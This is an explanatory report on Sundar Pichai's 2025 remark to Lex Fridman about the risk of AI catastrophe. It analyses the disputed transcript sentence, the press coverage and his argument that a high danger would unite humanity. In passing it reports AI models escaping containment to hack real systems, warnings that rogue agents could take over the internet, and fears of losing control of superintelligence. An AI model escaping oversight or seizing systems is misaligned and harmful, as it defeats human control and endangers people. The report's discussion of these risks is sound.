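# Sundar Pichai's 2025 Lex Fridman interview: the risk of AI catastrophe and the timing of AGI

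## What Pichai said about the risk of catastrophe

On 5 June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The interview is two hours and 18 minutes long. About a third of the way in, the two men spent roughly three minutes on whether AI might destroy civilisation. Transcripts differ on one sentence of Pichai's answer, and some versions, read literally, reverse its meaning.

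Google's position in AI was much stronger at the time of the interview than it had been a year earlier. In February 2024 its Gemini model had caused a scandal by changing the race of historical figures, which Pichai told staff was "totally unacceptable", according to Hetzner's *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (2024). Another Google product advised users to eat rocks, and there were murmurs about whether Pichai would keep his job, according to CMSWire. At its developer conference in May 2025, two weeks before the interview came out, Google (2025) reported over 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Its systems were processing over 480 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a month, about 50 times as many as a year before. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led every category of LMArena, a leaderboard based on users'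 votes, according to Free Press Journal's *Google I/O 2025* (2025). Pichai told Fridman that he had been setting the company up to "develop AGI responsibly", so the danger they discussed would come from something his own company is trying to build.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's official *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman loosely defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at the level of a human expert in many of the main fields of human work. He expects AGI to improve itself, presumably quickly, until it becomes artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far beyond people in all of those fields. P(doom) is a person's informal estimate of the probability that AGI and then ASI will destroy human civilisation. There is no agreed method for making this estimate, it usually comes without a deadline, and people differ over what counts as doom. An Axios column that OODA Loop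 reproduces defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, a narrower event than the end of civilisation, and puts Elon Musk's estimate as high as 20%.

### The exchange

Fridman raised the subject at about 0:44 in the official transcript. He called p(doom) a "ridiculous concept", put his own at about 10%, and asked whether Pichai ever thought about the long-term threat from ASI and what Pichai's p(doom) was.

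Pichai said he did think about the risk of catastrophe. He said he had always been excited about AI, but had also always felt that people must think actively about the risks and work "very, very hard" to make the technology turn out well. He said the question sometimes came up in Google's micro-kitchens, the office snack areas. He had earlier described talking there with senior researchers about how far AI progress could go.

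He then drew on his experience of running a company. If a leader can align the incentives of a large organisation so that everyone works towards the same goal, it can achieve "pretty much anything". Humanity is much harder to organise in that way, but Pichai thought that a serious enough danger might unite people. If p(doom) is really high, then at some point everyone has the same interest in lowering it, and people make more progress against it. He found this ironic and called the danger "self-modulating", meaning that it falls because people who see it act against it. The argument depends on a high danger leading to a common effort, and whether it would is a separate dispute. Pichai offered no example of this happening and no timetable.

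Pichai never gave a number for p(doom). At the end of his answer, he said that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", and that he had a lot of faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment".

Fridman did not press Pichai further. He praised the answer, agreed that people come together as a threat becomes "more concrete and real", and then raised the probability of doom without AI, which he thought people neglect. He argued that humans have other ways to destroy themselves, and that AI might make people smarter and kinder and ease the shortages that often lead to war. On this view, the risk of a future with AI should be compared with the risk of a future without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war and disease carry a 15% risk in a world without AI, and that AI cuts this to 5% but adds a 10% risk of its own. The two futures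 are then about equally dangerous, though AI's own contribution is still 10%. The argument changes what the risk from AI is compared with, without changing that risk itself. Pichai agreed, called the point insightful, and said that it would be good to have AI helping people with the hardest problems.

After a short break, Pichai and Fridman talked about Beam, Google's lifelike video-calling system. Pichai imagined the American and Chinese presidents using it with live translation to "make progress a bit more". This passing remark about a product was the closest he came in this part of the interview to describing how governments might cooperate.

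### The disputed sentence

Pichai's key sentence appears twice in the official transcript because the episode opens with highlights from the later conversation. The highlight, at 0:01:38, includes the words "but that doesn't mean" before the remark about underlying risk. Those words are missing from the main text, at about 0:46. According to a warning on the page, the transcript was made by people and may have errors.

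Three other transcripts help establish what Pichai said. Metacast's *#471* (2025) comes from a podcast app. Speak AI's *#471*, from a transcription company, is unedited and keeps many of Pichai's hesitations. CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026), from a site that collects interviews with executives, has been tidied. All three follow the audio edition, where advertisements delay the passage until about 0:52.

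| Transcript | Words after "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" | Does "faith in humanity" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, highlight | "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Yes |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, main text | "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Yes |
| Metacast | "But that doesn't mean, I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Yes |
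| Speak AI | As in the highlight, but with "ai" in place of "high" | Yes |
| CEOInterviews.AI | As in the highlight | No |

Pichai almost certainly did say "but that doesn't mean". Four of the five versions have the words, and it is hard to see why several transcribers would add them to a sentence that reads more easily without them. The main text of the official transcript also lacks small fillers, such as "like" and "you know", that Metacast has in the same passage, so whoever prepared it probably cut the phrase as a false start. (The odd "ai" in Speak AI is a software error that recurs all through that transcript, where it also replaces "time" and "mind". A few lines earlier "p(doom)" has turned into "freedom".)

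Pichai's words "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" can be read in two ways. He may have broken off after "mean" and started a new sentence, in which case he conceded that the risk is high. Or the words may form a single clause, in which case he denied thinking that the risk is high.

The best case for the denial is that Pichai had just reasoned about what would happen *if* p(doom) were high, and a careful speaker might want to add that he was not asserting that it is. The word "actually" fits this well enough. A chief executive also has obvious reasons not to tell a large audience that his main product is very dangerous.

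But the sentence does not make sense as a denial that the risk is high. People say "but that doesn't mean" to block a conclusion that a listener might otherwise draw. Pichai had just called himself optimistic, which might lead a listener to conclude that the risk is low, but not that it is high. The clause would naturally end as something like "that doesn't mean there's no danger", and a speaker who dropped that ending and stated the danger directly would produce exactly the words in the transcripts.

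Pichai's next words, "But I have a lot of faith in humanity", also fit a concession of high risk better than a denial. The "but" makes sense if he is contrasting his faith with a risk he has just conceded. If he had denied the risk, there would be little for the "but" to contrast, and "that moment", the one humanity is supposed to rise to, could refer only to the hypothetical several sentences earlier.

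Pichai also often breaks off mid-sentence. In Speak AI's transcript, just before the disputed words, he starts with "I will", repeats "I" several times and then says "I think I'm optimistic". A few minutes later, while discussing video calls between grandparents and grandchildren, he says that it will all "end up being very" and then begins a new sentence.

Fridman's reply is weak evidence. He spoke of the threat becoming real, which fits reading Pichai's sentence as a concession, but he was mostly responding to the idea that people rally against danger, and Pichai made that point on either reading. The comma in Metacast is also weak evidence, because it may mark a pause or just be a guess at punctuation.

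The flattest denial in print is in the CEOInterviews.AI transcript, which ends Pichai's answer at "pretty high". It leaves out the clause about faith in humanity, which appears in the other four transcripts and is the best clue to what he meant. This transcript is the least reliable of the five, although the site describes its summary of the interview as written from a "verified transcript". In Fridman's next remark it has people getting their "act" together, where the other transcripts have a ruder word, and it attributes several of his remarks about Beam to Pichai.

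His earlier statements are consistent with the concession but don't prove it. In 2018 he compared AI with fire, which "kills people, too", and said that humanity had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides (Fortune, 2023). When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him in April 2023 whether society was ready for AI, he said that there were two ways to think about it, and the first was "no", because institutions adapt slowly compared with the pace of the technology (Fortune, 2023). So he had a habit of acknowledging a danger while also expressing hope. He didn't say in either remark how large he thought the risk of catastrophe was.

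The concession is therefore the much better supported reading, and only something quite unexpected in Pichai's intonation would overturn it. It is not certain, because he never finished the clause he began. No clarification from Pichai or Google has come to light, and the Lex Fridman Podcast episode page carries no correction. Axios printed the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the disputed words, and Windows Central repeated that version. Fortune (2026) noted in August that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had signed a 2023 statement on mitigating the risk of human extinction from AI. Her signature shows that a senior Google figure takes the danger seriously, but it is not evidence of what Pichai meant.

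### How "optimistic" and "pretty high" fit together

Within a few seconds, Pichai called himself optimistic and called the "underlying risk" "pretty high". The two statements are compatible because they describe different quantities. The underlying risk is the danger before counting anything people would do in response to it, and the remaining risk is the danger after counting that response. Someone who lives on a flood plain behind a good sea wall can think the underlying risk of flooding is high and the remaining risk is low.

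A small formula makes the relation exact. Let *U* be the underlying risk and *s* the chance that the human response succeeds in averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The remaining risk *R* is then

*R* = *U* × (1 − *s*).

Pichai gave no numbers. For example, if the underlying risk were 40% and the response worked nine times out of ten, the remaining risk would be 4%.

His self-modulating argument adds that *s* grows with *U*, because a greater danger provokes a greater effort. Suppose that an underlying risk of 10% frightens hardly anyone, so the response has only a 20% chance of success. The remaining risk is 8%, twice what it was in the more dangerous case, where the underlying risk was 40%. A high underlying risk can therefore leave people safer than a moderate one, which is the irony Pichai mentioned. But this happens only if the chance of failure falls by a larger factor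 than the underlying risk rises. Here the underlying risk rises fourfold, while the chance of failure falls eightfold, from 80% to 10%. If the chance of failure had fallen only to 50%, the remaining risk in the more dangerous case would have been 20%, which is higher than 8%.

Part of the confusion is that Pichai used p(doom) for both the underlying risk and the remaining risk. Fridman had asked for the probability that civilisation ends. An estimate of that should already account for people's efforts to prevent it, so Fridman's 10% is a figure for remaining risk. When Pichai said that a high p(doom) would unite humanity and so reduce the danger, he must have meant the underlying risk, because a forecast that already counted this response would not fall again because of it. When he said that he was optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios, he meant the remaining risk. "Pretty high" is therefore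 not his answer to Fridman's question and is not comparable with Fridman's 10% or Musk's 20%. His answer was "optimistic", which could mean a remaining risk of 1% or, for someone who had feared much worse, 10%.

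## How the press and AI safety researchers received the remark

Some journalists reported Pichai's remark as an industry leader's admission that AI is dangerous, and others as a reassurance that people would deal with the danger in time. Several outlets changed its meaning when they shortened it, translated it or wrote headlines about it. AI safety researchers hardly mentioned the remark. No known published source accuses Pichai of dodging the question, even though he gave no number and his company builds the technology.

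### From outlet to outlet

PPC Land (2025), a news site for the marketing trade, published a reassuring version on 8 June 2025, three days after the interview. It led with the self-modulating argument and expanded it into four stages: a higher perceived probability of doom makes people more worried, their worry makes countries cooperate, cooperation speeds up safety research, and the research lowers the actual risk. PPC Land cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Covid-19 vaccines, nuclear arms treaties and, with reservations, climate policy.

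The stages and historical precedents in PPC Land's article do not appear in Pichai's answer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, his whole argument about humanity uniting takes a few sentences, in which he says "I think" six times. PPC Land made this hunch look like a worked-out theory with historical support, but its additions also made the argument better. Pichai spoke of p(doom) actually being high, while PPC Land wrote about people perceiving it as high, which fills a gap because people can respond only to a danger they notice. The article also discussed obstacles Pichai had not mentioned, such as geopolitical competition and the money at stake.

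On 16 June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column treated the remark as an admission, describing Pichai as an optimist who had "conceded" the risk. The column, which was about what would follow if the people warning of an AI catastrophe were right, quoted him as saying that he was optimistic about p(doom), "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

The "but" in this quotation shows that Axios used a version with the disputed words, because the main text of the official transcript has no "but" there. The ellipsis replaces "that doesn't mean I think". Omitting those words turned a sentence that could be read as a denial into a plain concession. Axios chose the better supported reading, but its readers could not have known that another was possible.

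The column also compared Pichai's remark with numerical estimates others had given of the risk: up to 20% from Elon Musk, about 10% from Fridman, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that the makers of AI see a one in ten, maybe one in five, chance that it will wipe out humanity. It asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds, or build one and let others board it.

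Pichai had not given any such odds, and the plane is a poor comparison for what he said. Passengers care about the danger that remains after pilots, mechanics and inspectors have done their work. Flying would be extremely dangerous without that work, and Pichai's "pretty high" described AI's danger before the equivalent work. The comparison applies to him only if the human response he hopes for doesn't come. Axios did report that hope, in the sentence after the quotation. The question about building the plane was the closest the coverage came to criticizing Pichai, but it concerned AI's makers in general and implied that they were reckless rather than evasive.

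Okemwa's article for the technology news site Windows Central, *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, copied the quotation from Axios, including the ellipsis. Its headline went further by applying "pretty high" to the *probability* of doom and dropping the word "underlying". Without that word, Pichai appears pessimistic about the outcome, although he had just called himself optimistic. The headline also described him as counting on humanity to rally against an "imminent" catastrophe, but he had given no date for a catastrophe and did not expect even AGI before 2030.

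Okemwa also cited "multiple reports" of a 99.999999% probability that AI will end humanity. That number is the top of the range given by one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, and is a poor basis for judging anyone else's view. The article's comparison with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more useful. Altman expected the arrival of AGI to have surprisingly little effect on society.

Other outlets changed Pichai's words inside quotation marks. In the web address of El Cronista's Spanish-language report, Pichai confesses that AI will destroy civilisation. The article itself is much milder. It correctly notes that he gave no figure, and quotes him as saying, in translation, that if the risk *were* really high, all of humanity would end up aligning to prevent it. Pichai had said "if p(doom) *is* actually high", which leaves the matter open. "Were" suggests that the risk is not high,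 the opposite of what the web address implies. The article also changes his "self-modulating aspect" to a "natural mechanism" of self-regulation, which sounds more dependable than anything he described.

iGotOffer's English-language blog post *Sundar Pichai* uses the same "were", describes a "self-regulating mechanism" and calls the risk "fairly high". The phrasing is so close to El Cronista's that the blogger probably translated a Spanish report back into English. The post also rearranges Pichai's answer, starting with the high risk and ending with the optimism, and omits "because of that", the words he used to link his optimism to its reason. Nothing in it is wildly wrong, but a reader could not reconstruct his argument from it.

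Axios' *Amodei on AI*, published in September 2025, reused the shortened quotation as background to a story about Amodei, who had just put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. This time Axios left out Pichai's hope that humanity would rally, so the quotation didn't explain how he could be optimistic while thinking the risk was high. The remark looked like a vaguer estimate of the same thing when placed next to Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20%.

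A year later, p(doom) attracted mass interest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* then collected numerical estimates from Musk, Amodei, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. It did not include Pichai, whose "pretty high" would have been hard to compare with their numbers.

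### What AI safety researchers and campaigners said

Few known comments from AI safety researchers or campaigners mention the remark specifically, and none is a considered response. The campaign group ControlAI includes it without comment on *AI Industry Leaders*, its page of statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The remark is the only statement by Pichai there, compared with eight by Altman.

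ControlAI kept the self-modulating argument, which most of the press had cut or paraphrased. Its wording matches the highlight at the start of the official transcript, with an ellipsis in place of the disputed words. The quotation stops at "pretty high", before Pichai expresses his faith in humanity. Both cuts make the remark read more like an admission. Omitting the disputed words is defensible on the better supported reading, but omitting his faith in humanity is harder to defend because it was his conclusion.

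*P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99%*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, wrongly reported that Pichai "also estimates ~10%". The 10% was Fridman's. The post drew on a search tool its author had built to cover 392 podcast episodes, and the tool may have matched the number to the wrong speaker because the question and answer are next to each other in the transcript. Commenters objected that guests on AI safety podcasts are unusually worried about AI and that "doom" means different things to different people, but none of them corrected the figure for Pichai.

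Pichai is also missing from other places where his remark might have appeared. *List of p(doom) values*, published by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, does not include him. The contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #120*, a June 2025 issue of his weekly newsletter, names five people under the week's audio, but not Pichai. This is weak evidence that Mowshowitz ignored the interview, because he could have discussed it elsewhere. No comment has come to light from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence.

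Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's companion site has a collection of expert warnings, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which also leaves Pichai out because it covers scientists and engineers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A footnote there is relevant to his answer, though it does not mention him. It criticises the habit of giving a single p(doom) and recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Someone may have a high p(doom) because they think catastrophe cannot be prevented, or because they think people could prevent it but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, it may give up, and the forecast may help cause the disaster.

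Pichai had combined the underlying and remaining risks under one name, and the separate estimates that the footnote recommends would have distinguished them. He expected a high p(doom) to make people work harder, but did not mention the concern, raised in the same footnote in *If Anyone Builds It*, that a badly explained one could make them despair.

### Why the remark stood out

The heads of the largest technology companies, with Musk the main exception, have usually played down the risk of extinction or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos,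 Amazon's founder, said on Fridman's podcast in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

By contrast, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all lead companies founded to build advanced AI, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Google belongs partly to each group, because it is one of the giants but owns DeepMind. Pichai had already been less dismissive than Nadella or Zuckerberg. In his *60 Minutes* interview of April 2023, he said that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The narrator then explained this as a matter of disinformation and fake images, but it is unclear whether Pichai had said something similar or the narrator was guessing. Fridman's question two years later was explicitly about the end of civilisation.

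The contrast with other chief executives is some evidence that warnings like Pichai's are sincere. Sceptics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to steer regulators towards distant problems. But if such talk were good for business, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would have had much the same reason to use it, and their leaders mostly did the opposite. The evidence is weaker for Pichai than for Amodei, because a remark accompanied by optimism and faith in humanity is unlikely to harm Google much.

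### The misreported BBC interview

In November 2025 another of Pichai's remarks was taken as a warning of doom, this time with no basis in what he had said. He was speaking to the BBC when Alphabet's shares had doubled in seven months and many investors feared a bubble. According to the BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, the interviewer asked whether Google would be immune if the AI bubble burst. Pichai replied, "I think no company is going to be immune, including us." He was talking about financial losses, and both CTV News and the headline of Axios' *Google CEO* (2025) reported the remark that way.

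Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes ‘Nobody Is Safe’ from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC* opened by claiming that no company would be immune from the "existential dangers" of advanced AI. The phrase "Nobody is safe" does not appear in the BBC's report. The article later contradicted its headline by correctly linking the remark to the bubble.

The rest of the article contains similar substitutions. Pichai had called the growth in AI investment an "extraordinary moment", but Inside Telecom applied "extraordinary" to predictions of doomsday. It also turned his warning that AI tools make mistakes into an acknowledgement that "AI doom models" are prone to errors. It looks as if someone took an ordinary business story and inserted the vocabulary of catastrophe. The article is not reliable evidence that Pichai repeated what he told Fridman.

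## Would high risk make humanity act?

Pichai's optimism depends on a short argument, which has three steps when written out in full:

1. If the danger is high, people will come to see that it is.
2. Once they see it, they will align against it.
3. Once they are aligned, they can solve the problem.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Pichai himself makes only the last two claims. He goes straight from a high p(doom) to a united humanity, which he expects "at some point".

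Pichai had used an earlier form of the argument on 31 March 2023, on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. When the hosts asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he gave no number and said only that there was a range of possibilities, including that one. He found hope in a comparison with climate change. Both problems affect everyone, and nobody can make AI safe alone, so he expected people to tackle it together over time. Kevin Roose, one of the hosts, found it odd that Pichai wanted people to worry and felt less worried himself because they did. Pichai answered that people get things wrong by not worrying, so it was a good sign that so many important people were concerned.

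Pichai's argument was more modest in 2023, when he took comfort from concern that already existed. In 2025 he predicted that a high danger would produce that concern.

The *Hard Fork* hosts also asked Pichai about an open letter, published that week, which called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Roose suggested that he could simply email his engineers to tell them to pause. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). He supported regulation but did not commit Google to a pause, although he predicted in the same interview that humanity would act together.

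### How much mobilisation the argument needs

The formula for remaining risk given earlier, *R* = *U* × (1 − *s*), puts the whole human response into one number. It helps to split *s* in two. Let *m* be the chance that people mobilise against the danger, and *e* the share of the risk that they remove if they do. Then

*R* = *U* × (1 − *m* × *e*).

The figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates by Pichai or anyone else.

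| Underlying risk *U* | Chance of mobilising *m* | Share removed *e* | Remaining risk *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

The first two rows show the irony Pichai described. The danger that starts out larger ends up slightly smaller than the other because it frightens people into acting. In the third row, people have an even chance of mobilising and halve the risk if they do, and the larger danger remains more than three times as high as the smaller one.

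The irony also holds only if the numbers are very favourable. For a 40% danger to end up below 9.1%, *m* × *e* has to exceed about 0.77, and since neither number can be above 1, each must exceed about 0.77 as well. *m* also covers two of Pichai's steps, seeing the danger and then aligning against it. If each of his three steps has a 90% chance of working, the remaining risk is 10.8%, which is above 9.1%, so the larger danger is still the worse one.

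### Seeing the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, that people will get no clear signal of when to act. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. When students sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. The students saw calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected nothing similar for AGI, because experts would disagree about how close it was until very late. The essay is about the arrival of AGI, not catastrophe, but people can explain away signs of danger in the same way.

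The best reply is that a harmful but survivable incident could alert people to the danger. Something like this happened in 2026. By August, supposedly contained AI models had hacked into real systems, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). In September, Evan Hubinger publicly backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, Axios reported. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

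Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind until July, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that there might be little time left to prevent it, according to Newtalk's *Google前研究員也發聲 警告AI恐消滅全人類* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Reuters. He thought people could still manage AI safely, but only if they coordinated to avoid a frantic race between companies.

Millions of people did come to see the danger, or at least heard about it, and the events of the autumn support this part of Pichai's argument best. But the way the alarm spread also fits Yudkowsky's account. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had put the risk at 10% or 20% well before September, to little effect. The public reacted when insiders stated the danger bluntly and put their names to it. Public concern is therefore a poor gauge of the danger, since a high risk could go unnoticed for years if nobody with the right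 standing described it plainly.

People can also turn against AI without worrying about catastrophe. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on it over jobs, power bills and data centres. A government could address all of those complaints without reducing the risk of extinction.

President Trump was not persuaded. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Newtalk reported that he called the industry's demands for regulation a hoax. His reaction matters because Pichai's argument depends on the danger being visible to those who can act on it, and few people have more power to do so than the American president.

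### Acting together

Even people who agree about a danger may each wait for someone else to act. When a problem affects everyone, a country or company that holds back bears all the disadvantages of doing so but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Pichai compared AI with climate change and reasoned that because AI affects everyone, everyone will respond. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments signed a United Nations treaty on climate change in 1992. Lack of awareness cannot be the main explanation, because concern about the climate is widespread.

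Pichai mentioned a more encouraging precedent in the same 2023 interview. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked researchers to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until someone had assessed the risks. Researchers largely complied. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for different kinds of experiment, and the American government issued guidelines the next year. They restrained a promising technology because of a possible danger, before any disaster had occurred. But this was easier than restraining AI would be. The researchers were a fairly small group, many of them dependent on public grants, and they had no investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that a slowdown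 in AI might be harder to arrange than Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons.

A good reply on Pichai's behalf is that a high enough danger changes what the competitors want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 6 if both go slowly, while a company that races alone gains 10 unless it causes a catastrophe, which leaves everyone with nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing alone is worth 9 on average, so each company is tempted to race. If the chance is 50%, racing alone is worth only 5, and each company would rather go slowly if the other does too. A danger that threatens the winner as well as the loser removes much of the reason to race alone. Climate change lacks this feature because no single country's emissions will ruin that country.

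Despite the danger, the companies still need to trust each other. If one company is going to race anyway, the other faces much the same risk whatever it does, and it gives up its chance of winning by holding back. The companies must also roughly agree on how large the danger is. A company that puts it at 10% will keep racing even if a rival that puts it at 50% urges it to stop.

Events on 12 September 2026 fit this picture well. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described how the leaders of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their models. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Workers at leading AI companies had already called for a slowdown,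 with some support from Altman, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In 2023 Pichai had objected that a company could achieve little by stopping alone, but now his main American competitors were saying they wanted to slow down too.

Saying so required little sacrifice. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Siegler had listed other unflattering explanations in August, including a wish to cut spending and a shortage of computing power. The companies could have these motives and still sincerely fear catastrophe, and some of their decisions did involve a sacrifice. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public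 in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision is better evidence of sincerity than a post on social media, although a company may have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

The agreement also left out some important parties. Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China. Amodei accepted that this limited his own proposal, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Under his plan, democracies would therefore use their lead to improve safety, but this would work only until the lead was gone, unless China joined in.

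American antitrust law may be another obstacle. It exists to stop rival companies from jointly holding back their products, and a coordinated slowdown at least looks like that. This is another reason to think Pichai was right in 2023 that companies would need governments. Aligning humanity requires an authority that can make an agreement lawful and enforce it, but in September the American president was dismissing the problem.

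According to Siegler, by August the White House had a plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry. Together with the companies' statements, this amounts to partial alignment among some of the people who matter, whereas Pichai had spoken of alignment among "all of humanity".

### Acting in time, and doing enough

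A high risk of catastrophe can limit itself only if people respond faster than the danger develops. Amodei warned in a September essay that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Governments seldom pass major laws that fast, let alone negotiate treaties. Some failures might also be permanent, so responding afterward would not help. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if it built it without better methods of alignment, meaning ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

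In Pichai's defence, the simplest response to a high risk is quick once someone has decided on it, because a company can stop training a model in a day. Stopping is also the best answer to the worry that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Unlike an asteroid, which would keep coming however well people cooperated, superintelligence can't threaten anyone until AI companies build it. A united humanity could decline to build it until someone had worked out how to control it. Preventing a catastrophe may therefore be easier than it looks if humanity is fully united, and most of the difficulty is in getting everyone to agree.

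Action by only some companies achieves much less. In August, with no formal agreement in place, OpenAI was pausing development of some models while it worked through possible problems with their alignment, according to Siegler. This is evidence that not every company will wait for the others. But a company that pauses alone delays a dangerous capability only until its nearest rival catches up. If it is three weeks ahead and pauses for six, the delay is three weeks at most.

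A company can also use a pause to make its own models safer, which may reduce the danger even if a rival catches up. But *e*, the share of the risk that a response removes, is likely to be small when one company acts alone. Not everyone acted in the autumn, so what happened then did not show that *e* would be large if everyone did.

### Confidence that others will act

Pichai's argument could also undermine itself by reassuring people. Someone who hears that humanity will rise to the occasion may decide to leave the work to others. In the first row of the table, the remaining risk is 7.6% because people are 90% likely to mobilise. If that figure reassures them so much that they become only 50% likely to mobilise, the remaining risk rises to 22%.

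Pichai's answer to this, which he gave Roose in 2023, is that his optimism depends on people being worried, so nobody should take it as permission to stop worrying. Hopelessness would also weaken the response, and a leader who wants people to make an effort has to tell them it can succeed. But this defence works better for an ordinary listener than for Pichai. He runs one of the few companies whose decisions help determine how large the danger is, so his faith in humanity has to include some expectation about how Google will act.

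Pichai returned to the subject in May 2026, in Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026). The only transcript available for this report is a machine-made one from CEOInterviews.AI, whose version of the Fridman interview was unreliable, so his exact words may differ slightly. The hosts cited a poll in which about 35% of people thought AI mostly bad and only about 16% thought it mostly good. Pichai considered the concern healthy. He said democracies need engaged citizens who make their preferences known, and that this "causes action in society". His answer partly fills a gap in what he told Fridman by describing how public worry can lead to political decisions.

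He also called the government's plans to review models before release prudent, though he wanted to wait for the details and hoped reviews would not slow things down too much. He thought the right balance might shift as the technology advanced. When the hosts asked whether Google had a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI, he said responsible companies approaching that point would consult widely outside their own organisations. "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," he added. He did not say how Google would recognise those stages, whom it would consult, or what it would do if a competitor refused to slow down.

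Meanwhile Google was trying to catch up. Pichai admitted in the same interview that it was "a bit behind" on AI agents that write software. On an earnings call in July, he told investors that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). He also reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year on strong demand for AI (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Two weeks later he announced changes at Google DeepMind in a message titled *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). A company can race now and hope to stop racing near AGI without contradicting itself. But every company in the race can do the same, and each can believe that the time to stop is still some way off.

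In September, when the moment to act seemed to have arrived for Pichai's competitors, Hassabis gave Google's most prominent answer. He wrote that Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward" and that the details needed working through, but he did not commit Google to delaying anything. Berkowitz's account of the day includes nothing from Pichai. Kanchwala reports in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that in October James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said that existential risks must be taken seriously and that AI's capabilities should not outrun the management of its risks.

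## Uneven AI abilities and AGI shortly after 2030

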